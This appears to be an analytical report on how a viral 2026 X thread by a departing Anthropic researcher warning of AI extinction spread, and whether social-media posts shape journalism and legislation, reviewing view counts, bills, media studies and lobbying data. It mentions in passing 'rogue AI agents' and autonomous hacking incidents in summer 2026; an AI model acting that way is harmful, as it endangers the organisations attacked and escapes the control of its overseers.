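| 10 | 15 million | 7.5 million | 3% |

The first row is almost certainly wrong, because only about 49 million American adults use X and they can't all have looked at it in the same two days. An average of three would mean that about half of them saw the post, which is a lot but conceivable for the biggest story on the site. A range of 15 to 50 million people worldwide seems reasonable. Automated accounts would lower this range, and a smaller American share would make the higher figures easier to believe.

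Several news reports counted views as people or accounts. Huamani, writing for the Associated Press, reported that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". The summary of the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), as *Fortune* republished it, described posts "seen by 100 million people", and Lichtenberg wrote of 100 million accounts. At three to ten views per person, 100 million views come from 10 to 33 million people, so these reports may have overstated the audience by a factor of three to ten.

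However, the view count leaves out people who heard about the thread from television, a newspaper or the singer Sheryl Crow. That audience could easily be larger than the one on X. Most of them probably saw or heard only a headline or a short quotation, without Coxon's explanation of the race or his hopes for an agreement to slow down.

### Did the thread produce a bill?

Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell", Lichtenberg reports. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a five-step plan on X that included certifying new models and creating a new federal agency. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, prepared a closed briefing with Hinton and other experts for his colleagues.

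In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. In a letter quoted by City AM, Jones urged the government to raise the subject at the G7 and G20. He said some people feared the end of humanity while others saw marketing hype, and concluded that "either way, governments must now step in".

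Some reports credited the thread with much more. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the thread had united three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill: Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that the resignation had "motivated largely" their bill, and attributed this to people who had spoken to the news site Semafor. But in the Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported only that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and described the bill as already "in-the-works".

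The bill was already in the works. On 30 July, almost six weeks before Coxon posted, Klobuchar announced at a Senate hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess. Whitford reported this the same day in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (2026). The two senators had also worked together on an earlier AI bill, according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025). Coxon happened to resign just as the recess was ending, when the new bill was already due.

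In June 2025, Cruz wanted only light-touch regulation. After the thread, he announced on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Whitford's report names only the other two, so it doesn't show when Cruz joined them. The thread might have persuaded him to join, or to say so in public, but so might the summer's hacking incidents.

Several other proposals have a similar history. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) separates the efforts that appeared in the week after the warnings from older ones the warnings revived.

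| Measure | Before 8 September | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz: federal oversight of the gravest risks | Klobuchar announced on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill | Senators were still negotiating on 14 September |
| Lieu and Moran: a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems | Introduced on 23 July | Lieu promoted it again |
| Hawley and Blumenthal: a federal programme to assess AI systems | Already written | Both senators pressed for a vote |
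| Trahan and Obernolte: the Frontier Act, a broad AI law | Already proposed | Both sponsors championed it |
| Sanders: a ban on superintelligence | Unclear when work began | Planned by 10 September, unveiled on 23 September |
| Fry and Subramanyam: a caucus on small AI businesses | No announcement | Founders announced it within a week |

The only clearly new item is the caucus, a group of House members who want to start work on a federal framework and give small companies a say in it. Sanders's bill may also be new. It would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet (Barrett, 2026). Gold already knew of the plan for a ban two days after Coxon's thread, which is very little time to conceive and draft such a large bill, though the thread may have sped it up.

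The documents from that month cite the hacking incidents at least as much as Coxon. In the letter that Solender quotes, Hawley and Blumenthal justified their demand for a vote by saying that rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. On 16 September, a coalition of campaign groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites the summer's incidents first and then "multiple whistleblower accounts", so campaigners were using the resignation as an argument within eight days.

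By mid-September, the Senate negotiators were discussing fairly strong powers for the government. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Rozen considered the bill unlikely to pass. President Trump maintained that existing powers were enough, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" on Truth Social, his own platform. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

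The thread brought attention and perhaps urgency to bills that senators and representatives had mostly started already. This matters because some bills fail from neglect, but it is a much smaller effect than getting three senators to agree.

### Why did this warning spread so much further?

| Date | Warning | Who was behind it | Recorded size |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Letter asking for a six-month pause | Future of Life Institute, with Musk among the signers | One-day jump in tweets mentioning risk, danger or harm |
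| May 2023 | 22-word statement on extinction | Center for AI Safety, with leading researchers and company heads | No comparable view count |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike's resignation | A leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma's resignation | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | Letter on pacing AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | No comparable view count |
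| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation | Pretraining researcher, four months at Anthropic | Over 150 million views in two days |

Coxon's post got about 150 times as many views as Sharma's, the most comparable post. Both men were leaving Anthropic, they posted seven months apart, and both counts cover roughly the first two days. Growth in X's use can't explain the difference, because a smaller share of American adults used X in 2026 than in 2025.

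Seniority can't explain the difference in reach either. Leike had helped to run a major safety programme and Hinton had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, while few people outside the two companies had probably heard of Coxon. Being an insider probably helped Coxon, because an outsider would have had nothing to back up the same claims about what AI researchers say in private. But Leike and Sharma were also insiders, so this doesn't explain the difference.

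His colleagues' support is a more likely cause. It came while the views were still climbing fast, and it gave reporters a second story, that a serving head of alignment research at Anthropic thought his field had a greater than one in ten chance of failing to prevent extinction within a decade. But Hubinger and Marks may also have spoken up because the thread was already spreading, and people would have taken much less notice of their replies under a post with ten thousand views. Most likely the thread and the replies each brought attention to the other, and a running total of views can't show how much each contributed.

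Timing must have mattered too. Lichtenberg emphasises growing public hostility to data centres, which were barely a political issue when Hinton and Leike spoke. By September people had also had seven weeks to absorb the Hugging Face attack. Two days before the thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own worries about AI systems that improve themselves. This timing helps explain why politicians reacted so fast, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 150-fold gap. Sharma posted just as opinion on data centres was turning, and the July letter came out right after the Hugging Face attack, with far more senior names on it. By Lichtenberg's account, neither drew a political response like the one in September.

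The ranking algorithm surely enlarged the difference, since a short first post accusing two famous companies of gambling with everyone's lives is just what people reply to and repost. But X had released the code for its Grok-based feed in January, before Sharma resigned, so a switch to that system can't account for the difference between the two men. (The update in May might account for some of it.)

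The remaining explanation is chance, which is usually underrated. Lichtenberg connects the episode with research on cascades, in which small accidents at the start, such as who was online that evening or which large account reposted a message first, can decide which message spreads widely. On a platform that promotes posts already getting attention, a slightly luckier start can lead to a much larger total.

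Comparing these six episodes also raises a selection problem. Nobody would be comparing them in such detail if Coxon's thread had got 2 million views, and it is easy to find something special about any huge success afterwards. His colleagues' support and the summer's incidents probably made a large response much more likely, but neither makes 150 million views predictable. If a better-known researcher resigned next month with the same message and the same support from colleagues, the announcement could plausibly get only a few million views.

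## Do posts on X influence what journalists report?

Coxon's thread made the news within a day, but it drew so much attention that almost any editor would have covered it. Most posts about AI extinction make the news only if a reporter sees them and decides they are worth a story. Experiments suggest that many journalists take ordinary posts seriously, but it is much less clear how often this changes what they publish.

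### Do journalists treat tweets as news?

The most direct test is *Twitter's Influence on News Judgment*, which Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux published online in 2018. In an online survey, they randomly assigned 212 working US journalists to see items that looked like either tweets or headlines from the Associated Press wire, which supplies finished stories to newsrooms. The journalists rated how newsworthy the items were, and McGregor and Molyneux compared the ratings with how much each journalist used Twitter for work and how long they had been in the job.

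Journalists who used Twitter little in their work rated the tweets as less newsworthy than the wire headlines. Those who used it routinely, and those with less experience, rated the two as equally newsworthy, even though anyone can write a tweet and a wire headline has been past a reporter and an editor. McGregor and Molyneux worried that this could encourage pack journalism, in which reporters all chase the same story. But they also thought Twitter could bring a wider range of voices into the news, and that light users might be dismissing things their colleagues would recognise as news.

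The experiment detected no difference in how newsworthy routine Twitter users found the two formats, but it was fairly small. If about 106 journalists saw each format and half of them were routine users, this comparison had about 53 people on each side and could easily have missed a gap of a third of a standard deviation. McGregor and Molyneux also randomized only the format, not how much the journalists used Twitter. Some reporters may use it heavily because they already think tweets make good stories.

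A survey experiment also leaves out most of what happens between a post and an article. The participants had to look at the tweets, whereas a working reporter might never see a given post. They could call something newsworthy without taking time from another story to write about it or needing an editor's approval. Real posts come with an author, a view count and replies from colleagues, any of which might matter more than the format.

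The result is also hard to apply to AI extinction because the experiment tested whether journalists discount news because it appears in a tweet, and a campaigner's post is often an argument with no news in it. A reporter who trusted Twitter completely could still find nothing in it to report. The result is therefore more relevant to posts that announce news, such as a resignation or a new open letter, than to posts that repeat the case for why superintelligence would be dangerous.

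### Tweets as a guide to public opinion

Reporters also use posts to judge what the public thinks. Beckers and Strikovic (2026), in *From the Streets to the Tweets*, tested this on 143 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The experiment varied whether information about public opinion came from Twitter or a traditional source, and whether it was an overall figure or a few individual quotations. The journalists judged how representative the information was and estimated public opinion themselves.

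The journalists considered opinion polls more representative than references to opinion on Twitter, but a selection of tweets by ordinary citizens influenced their estimates more than anything else, including the polls. The effect was strongest for soft news, such as lifestyle and entertainment.

A reporter who reads fifty frightened replies to a warning about AI might therefore conclude that the public is terrified, even with a poll at hand that shows otherwise. Fifty jokes could have the opposite effect. Either impression could change how the reporter presents the story, though Beckers and Strikovic measured journalists' estimates of public opinion, not their articles. The effect may be weaker for AI extinction than for soft news, at least when political or science reporters cover it.

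*Shifting Sources, Shifting Views* (2026) compares surveys of political journalists in Flanders from 2018 and 2022 and reports a marked increase in their reliance on social platforms as a source. The more importance journalists gave to these platforms, the more right-wing they believed their audiences to be. The platforms may have given them that impression, or journalists who already believed it may have paid more attention to the platforms. Musk bought Twitter in 2022, so the surveys can't show what happened afterwards.

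### Do the older results still hold on X?

No one seems to have published a repeat of McGregor and Molyneux's experiment since Musk took over Twitter, so the evidence since then is indirect. An analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that journalists tweeted only 3% less on average in the weeks after the takeover, while those at right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart tweeted more. The analysis did not measure how much journalists read on the platform.

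Later accounts suggest that some journalists' reading habits have changed too. An editor at the *Los Angeles Times* told Columbia Journalism Review in 2024 that she used to open Twitter when news broke, partly to look for thoughts that could become an article, but no longer did. The reporter Kate Knibbs still found the platform "extremely useful". She told Nieman Reports' *News Organizations Are Leaving Twitter. What About You?* that she needs primary sources before other outlets have written their articles. Reporters who cover AI are probably more like Knibbs than the editor.

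X's feed has also changed. Gauthier and colleagues found that its algorithm demotes posts by traditional media. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) also found less news in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, though the news was of better quality. A reporter using the default feed presumably sees fewer stories by competitors and relatively more posts by activists and other individuals. If so, X has become less useful for following the news, but campaigners may find it easier to get a reporter's attention there.

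The older results probably still describe journalists who depend on X, but fewer journalists now do. McGregor and Molyneux's finding about light users suggests that the others will take posts less seriously as they use X less. This assumes that regular use caused journalists to take posts more seriously, which the experiment couldn't establish.

### How do reporters choose extinction stories?

In *Hype vs. Doom*, Braun and Eckert describe a workshop where German technology journalists and editors said that newsrooms cover AI mainly when something new, unexpected or problematic happens, which leaves little time for longer analysis. Few newsrooms have much expertise in AI, and the journalists who do often acquired it in their free time. Participants blamed the way algorithms distribute attention, more than traditional news values, for coverage that swings between salvation and doom.

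This helps explain why resignations and open letters get so much press coverage. The argument that AI could cause human extinction has changed little in years, so a new person endorsing it is more newsworthy than the argument itself. A reporter with no technical training can also report accurately that a famous scientist is afraid without deciding whether the scientist is right.

British coverage from the months after ChatGPT's release fits this pattern. For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation, Horváthová (2025) collected 196 relevant articles published in 33 newspapers between 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing. She analysed five closely and found that they typically introduced the risk by quoting someone influential and soon changed the subject. Five articles are too few to represent the British press, but her observation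 about passing mentions comes from the larger collection. Horváthová says she began the project as a critic of the focus on distant apocalypses.

One of the five, *The Independent*'s 439-word report on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, included a tweet from the organisation along with quotations from Hinton, Altman and others. The newspaper ran the article because of the statement and its signers, and used the tweet as a convenient quotation. Counting the articles that embed a post will therefore overestimate how many stories began on X.

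Editors also know that frightening stories get read. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of what she calls AI panic, collected examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A *Guardian* journalist said his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its best-case counterpart. An essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. Weiss-Blatt picked these successes to make a point, and nobody has a list of the extinction articles that few people read. The *Guardian* comparison is still useful because the two articles were a natural pair.

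Weiss-Blatt also asked AI journalists why coverage of AI was so much more extreme than earlier coverage of social media. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* said that people pay more attention to threats, and that AI differs from other technologies because it might act on its own. Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* pointed to a lifetime of films about machines taking over. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that reporters hold nobody accountable by congratulating a company. These reasons would all push reporters towards extinction stories even if X didn't exist. But Weiss-Blatt was asking about tone, so the interviews don't show where reporters found their stories.

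### Does the press exaggerate the risk or neglect it?

Some critics say that journalists amplify alarm. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the US press of spending weeks in September telling people that software had become aware and was about to kill everyone. He thinks the technology industry persuaded reporters to do this. Weiss-Blatt instead blames the donors and organisations around effective altruism, and complains that articles quote their warnings without mentioning who pays for them. Émile Torres (2026), who spent ten years in the movement, makes a similar complaint in *The Media Is Failing Us*, saying that many journalists who interview people like Coxon know little about the worldview behind the warnings.

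*The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes the opposite complaint, that the press gives AI too little attention. It argues that more reporting could reveal current and future risks and push policymakers to act. Some journalists would object on principle to reporting on future risks. Charlie Warzel told Straight Arrow, in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, that a healthy press should concentrate on what AI can do now and avoid hypotheticals about the future. A newsroom that followed this advice strictly would cover an AI system breaking into another company's computers, but not the argument that a later system could kill everyone.

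Researchers have counted enough articles to test both complaints, at least up to autumn 2024. The case for exaggeration looks strongest in early 2023. Horváthová cites Roe and Perkins's study of UK headlines from the first five months of that year, in which "impending danger" was the most common theme, accounting for 248 headlines (37%). Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), found that the language of warning took up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which ones. Such articles could leave readers worried without knowing whether the danger was fraud, unemployment or extinction.

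However, news is generally negative, and by one measure North American newspapers were less negative about AI than about other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to identify the tone of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They compared these with 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America, an estimated 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of the others.

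North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. That adjustment probably removes too much, because an article warning that AI is dangerous will count as negative because of the warning. The direct comparison with other news is more convincing. Neither result is specific to extinction, since the cautionary lessons also cover things like bias, greed and exploitation.

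Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, come closer to measuring how much attention extinction gets. They sorted the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, into seven categories. In the US, 37% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations", the category that includes extinction. That category also includes ordinary failures, such as chatbots with weak safeguards, so the share that discussed extinction must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

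Within that category, right-leaning US outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote more about systems that don't work properly. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this difference but don't quantify it. They also had to leave out paywalled articles, so the sample underrepresents some of the newspapers that legislators and their staff are most likely to read.

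Both complaints can be true of the same newspaper, because it can print frightening headlines for weeks without explaining how AI might kill anyone. Horváthová's passing mentions seem to fit this pattern. Linehan (2026) complained in his *Irish Times* media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, after the Coxon thread that coverage of the debate gave readers too few answers. If that is typical, a campaigner who gets a post into the news has probably made more people aware that some experts are worried, but has not given them the argument.

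### Other ways into the newsroom

If coverage of AI extinction risk increases after a campaign on X, the posts may not be the cause, because the AI safety movement also funds journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at news organisations for several months and pays their salaries. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell has placed reporters at organisations including Bloomberg, *Time*, *The Guardian* and NBC News, and its donors include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

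OpenAI complained privately to NBC about a story by one of these fellows, pointing out that the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned, was among Tarbell's funders (Roush, 2025, *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*). Tarbell told Semafor that it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and what its fellows write (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Even if the firewall is perfect, a newsroom with an extra reporter working full time on AI will probably publish more about its risks, regardless of what is popular on X.

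## Do posts on X influence legislators, their staff and regulators?

A warning that starts on X can reach legislators and their staff through a newspaper. They also hear from constituents, lobbyists and one another, so it is hard to isolate a post's effect. Political scientists have measured whether politicians take up an issue before or after the public tweets about it, but not for AI. On AI extinction risk, the best evidence comes from a few traceable episodes and from people who have lobbied legislators in person.

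### Do legislators follow the public on Twitter?

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, compared about 650,000 tweets that members of the 113th US Congress sent in 2013 and 2014 with tweets by four samples of American users. The general public sample was about 25,000 randomly chosen accounts, and the attentive public sample was 10,000 people who followed at least one of five large news outlets. The Democratic supporters were 10,000 people who followed at least three Democrats in Congress and no Republicans, and the Republican supporters were chosen by the reverse rule. The researchers also collected tweets by 36 news organisations.

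The researchers sorted the tweets by topic using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that identifies words that tend to appear together. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of word probabilities. Each document contained all the tweets by one party's members in one chamber on one day. The researchers set the number of topics at 100, dropped nonpolitical ones such as Valentine's Day, and merged duplicates, leaving 46 issues, including gun violence, Ebola and the minimum wage. They then estimated how much of each public's tweeting concerned the same issues.

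The list therefore comes from subjects Congress was already tweeting about. Fitting the method to everyone's tweets gave similar results, but the list could easily omit a subject that worried some users and no legislators, as AI extinction risk may have in 2013.

The next step was vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention to an issue from all the groups' attention to it over the previous seven days:

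Z(i, j, t) = α(j) + Σ β(i, k, p) × Z(k, j, t − p) + error

Y is the share of group i's tweets on day t that concern issue j, and Z is its log odds, log(Y / (1 − Y)). The sum runs over every group k, including group i itself, and over lags p of one to seven days. The term α(j) accounts for some issues consistently getting more attention than others. For example, Democratic supporters count as leading Democrats in Congress if their tweets about gun violence help to predict what those members tweet over the following week, beyond what the members' own earlier tweets predict.

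Barberá and colleagues simulated a jump from 0% to 10% in one group's attention to an issue, then added up the extra attention, in percentage points, that Congress would give the issue over the next 15 days.

| Group whose attention jumps | Democrats in Congress, one-day jump | Republicans in Congress, one-day jump | Democrats in Congress, lasting jump | Republicans in Congress, lasting jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
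| Their own party's supporters | 3 | 3 | 7 | Similar to Democrats |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 | 5.75 | 4.25 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

These effects are modest, since 3 points over 15 days is about a fifth of a point a day. But the effects in the other direction were smaller. After a one-day jump among Republicans in Congress, Republican supporters added 1.25 points, and after one among Democrats in Congress they added 0.75. Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators follow the public more than they lead it. That conclusion depends on comparing jumps of equal size, but in practice members of Congress make more of the large jumps, because they devote much more of their tweeting to politics than even their supporters do.

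Barberá and colleagues also conclude that legislators respond most to their own supporters, less to attentive citizens, and very little to the general public. Their figures support the claim about supporters better than the claim about the general public. For a one-day jump, the general public's effect was only a quarter of a point smaller than the attentive public's. The general public matters less mainly because it rarely devotes a tenth of its tweets to any political issue. Legislators also responded more to their supporters on issues those supporters already cared about, which puts campaigns on subjects that few partisans discuss at a disadvantage.

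These findings don't show that Twitter influenced Congress. Barberá and colleagues used tweets as a stand-in for attention, and said they weren't testing whether Twitter is a useful tool for setting the agenda. A senator who tweets about the minimum wage a few days after Democratic voters do may have heard about it at a town hall or seen a poll. They also cite a survey in which politicians gave constituents' social media messages some attention, but less weight than other contact.

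The model can't rule out a common cause either, since a legislator's office may simply take longer than ordinary users to comment on the same event. For example, LaCasse reports that in September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley sent a letter with 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's response to it. Posts on X came before his letter, but they may both have been responses to the attack.

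Jumps in news organisations' attention also predicted later attention in Congress, more strongly than the reverse. News organisations followed the interests of party supporters more closely than those of the general public, so legislators who appear to be responding to their supporters may sometimes be responding to the news.

### Do newspapers or politicians move first?

In *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of model to Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. They trained software to recognise four issues (the environment, Europe, gender equality and immigration) in 2.78 million newspaper articles, about 6,500 tweets by parties and 210,000 tweets by politicians. Overall, newspapers, parties and politicians influenced one another to about the same degree.

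The exception was the environment, where parties' tweets predicted newspaper coverage better than coverage predicted the tweets. When the parties' attention to the environment jumped ten percentage points in one day, newspapers' attention was predicted to rise about 3 points over the next week, which Gilardi and colleagues translate into about 800 articles. That seems far too many for tweets to have caused, because the parties together posted only about nine tweets a day, so a ten-point jump is roughly one extra tweet. Although the model controlled for press releases, the parties were probably tweeting about events that newspapers were also about to cover.

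Gilardi and colleagues suggest that the climate strikes of 2019, which campaigners organised outside the parties, made newspapers more willing to report what parties said about climate. If so, campaigners could help sympathetic politicians get into the news without winning over any others. But the explanation doesn't fit Switzerland's huge women's strike that year, because parties' tweets about gender had no statistically significant effect on coverage.

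### Two warnings that reached the top

In spring 2023, two warnings about AI extinction reached senior politicians quickly enough that we can trace each step. The first was Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* on 29 March. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on training large new models, and expected that a superhumanly intelligent AI built under current conditions would kill everyone.

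At the White House briefing the next afternoon (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News put the claim to the press secretary. He told her that an expert thought "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and the room laughed, according to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*. Doocy asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes her reply: "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something." A post on an AI safety forum, *Keep Making AI Safety News*, described her eventual answer as serious but vague.

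None of these steps required social media. *Time* brought the argument to a large audience, and the open letter had been in the news for two days when Doocy asked about it. He may have come across the essay on Twitter, but a White House reporter preparing questions about the letter could just as easily have seen the essay in the magazine or heard about it from a colleague. He needed only a seat in the briefing room to ask his question. Social media probably mattered more afterwards, when people shared clips of the exchange.

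The episode got enough attention for the White House to respond in public. *Keep Making AI Safety News* went further and inferred that the president had "in all likelihood" heard of AI safety. He may well have, but a press secretary can answer a question without mentioning it to the president.

The other warning was the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words about the risk of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, say she "literally echoed" it. Repeating the wording is better evidence of the statement's influence than expressing a similar sentiment would be, because the wording identifies the source.

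It is unclear how the statement reached her speechwriters, but they had more than three months to find it. It was on the Center's website, and newspapers around the world reported it. Even without Twitter, editors would have wanted to report that the heads of three leading AI companies thought their technology might kill everyone. Posts probably helped the statement spread, but the signatures and press coverage seem enough to have brought it to the speechwriters' attention.

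It is also doubtful that the statement changed what von der Leyen wanted to do. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), by the head of journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, points out that she praised the American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds after quoting it. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He argues that talk of extinction helped the companies by distracting from present harms. His only evidence for this is the order of events, and the companies were lobbying against the Act anyway. But the speech at least shows that a politician can quote a warning while favouring policies its authors would consider inadequate.

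The UK parliament probably would not have invited Coxon to give evidence without a thread on X, since it could have chosen from many better-known critics of the AI companies. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported the invitation on 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned. The people who invited him may still have read about him in a newspaper, as may the senators who responded to him in Washington.

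### How campaigners get meetings

Some people who have lobbied on AI extinction risk have published figures on their meetings, which they mostly got by email. In the dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash Wasil, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He sent staff who handled technology policy a short message mentioning that he was preparing a response to a federal consultation on AI, and many replied.

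Most of the staff Wasil met had no settled view and were eager to ask basic questions, such as what a large language model is. He had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Many seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that somebody else was. About one office in ten was interested in introducing a bill or helping with someone else's. By the end he counted about four staff members (three Democrats and one Republican), or roughly one for every fifteen meetings, who cared a lot about the risk and were well placed to advance legislation.

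Wasil's account has limits. He warns that congressional staff are polite to visitors, and he mostly met junior or mid-level ones. He also rarely emphasised loss of control, listing it among other dangers, so staff weren't always responding warmly to the argument about superintelligence. He doubts that he could have got so many meetings about any other subject. Public excitement about ChatGPT had made staff want to learn about AI, and social media surely contributed to that excitement, though it would be very hard to say how much.

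In an online discussion among effective altruists, one person argued that many top staffers use Twitter and are easy to reach there. They guessed that someone who posted for three hours a week could be talking to staff in a chosen policy area after about six months. Another person agreed that Twitter was underrated but objected that anyone who has been in Washington for a while can easily get one meeting. In their view, staff have little use for a visitor who can't discuss an issue in more depth than a tweet, and real influence usually comes after the third or fourth meeting, once there is some trust.

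Wasil's experience supports the reply. He got dozens of meetings in two months from cold emails, so six months of posting looks like a slow way to get one. Staff kept asking him for draft legislation, which he didn't have. The Center for AI Safety later helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing of AI models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Companies with enormous audiences also choose meetings to explain things to legislators. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the hacking abilities of their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

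The largest published figures come from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. It briefs legislators and then asks them to sign a public statement. The British version says that experts consider AI an extinction risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) gives results up to 5 May 2026, and *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) gives newer ones for Canada.

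| Effort | Period | Contacts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil, US Congress | May to June 2023 | 50 to 70 meetings with staff | About 4 strong allies |
| ControlAI briefings, UK | December 2024 to May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | Most of 125 signatures |
| Emails from ControlAI's UK subscribers | Mainly from mid-2025 | More than 10,000 emails | 5 to 10 signatures |
| ControlAI briefings, Canada | July 2025 to November 2026 | More than 200 briefings, over 135 legislators | Over 40 public supporters |

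About 48.5% of the British politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If each meeting was with one politician, that is about 78 signatures, so dozens of others presumably signed by email or before their meeting had properly started. Subscribers' emails, the closest these figures come to online mobilisation, produced one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. They were far less effective per contact than briefings, but took far less of ControlAI's staff time.

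All these figures come from ControlAI or its allies. The assessment discloses that lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and that ControlAI commented on the text before publication. The politicians who accepted a briefing were not chosen at random and were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the email, so some might have signed without one. Even so, about three staff with no contacts in Parliament collected 125 signatures in 16 months, and it is hard to believe that most of those politicians would have endorsed such a statement unprompted.

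Lobbyists seem to rely on existing material for much of their persuading. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a ControlAI adviser, describes what worked in her meetings up to May 2025. More than 80% of the parliamentarians she met knew little about AI beyond using a chatbot for simple tasks. When she told them that AI could cause extinction, they asked how, but when she showed them the Center for AI Safety's statement, they read the list of famous signers and started to take the claim seriously. She also brought opinion polls and newspaper articles, and politicians often asked to keep the articles. If a post on X leads to an article, a lobbyist could therefore give that article to a legislator a year later.

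This also makes it hard to credit Coxon's thread with British lawmakers' call for a superintelligence ban that September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported on 15 September 2026 that more than 70 MPs and peers had signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Sobel already supported ControlAI, and in March he had drafted an amendment, with its input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. By May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed ControlAI's statement. If many of them also signed the letter to Burnham, ControlAI's year and a half of meetings did more to produce it than a week of posts.

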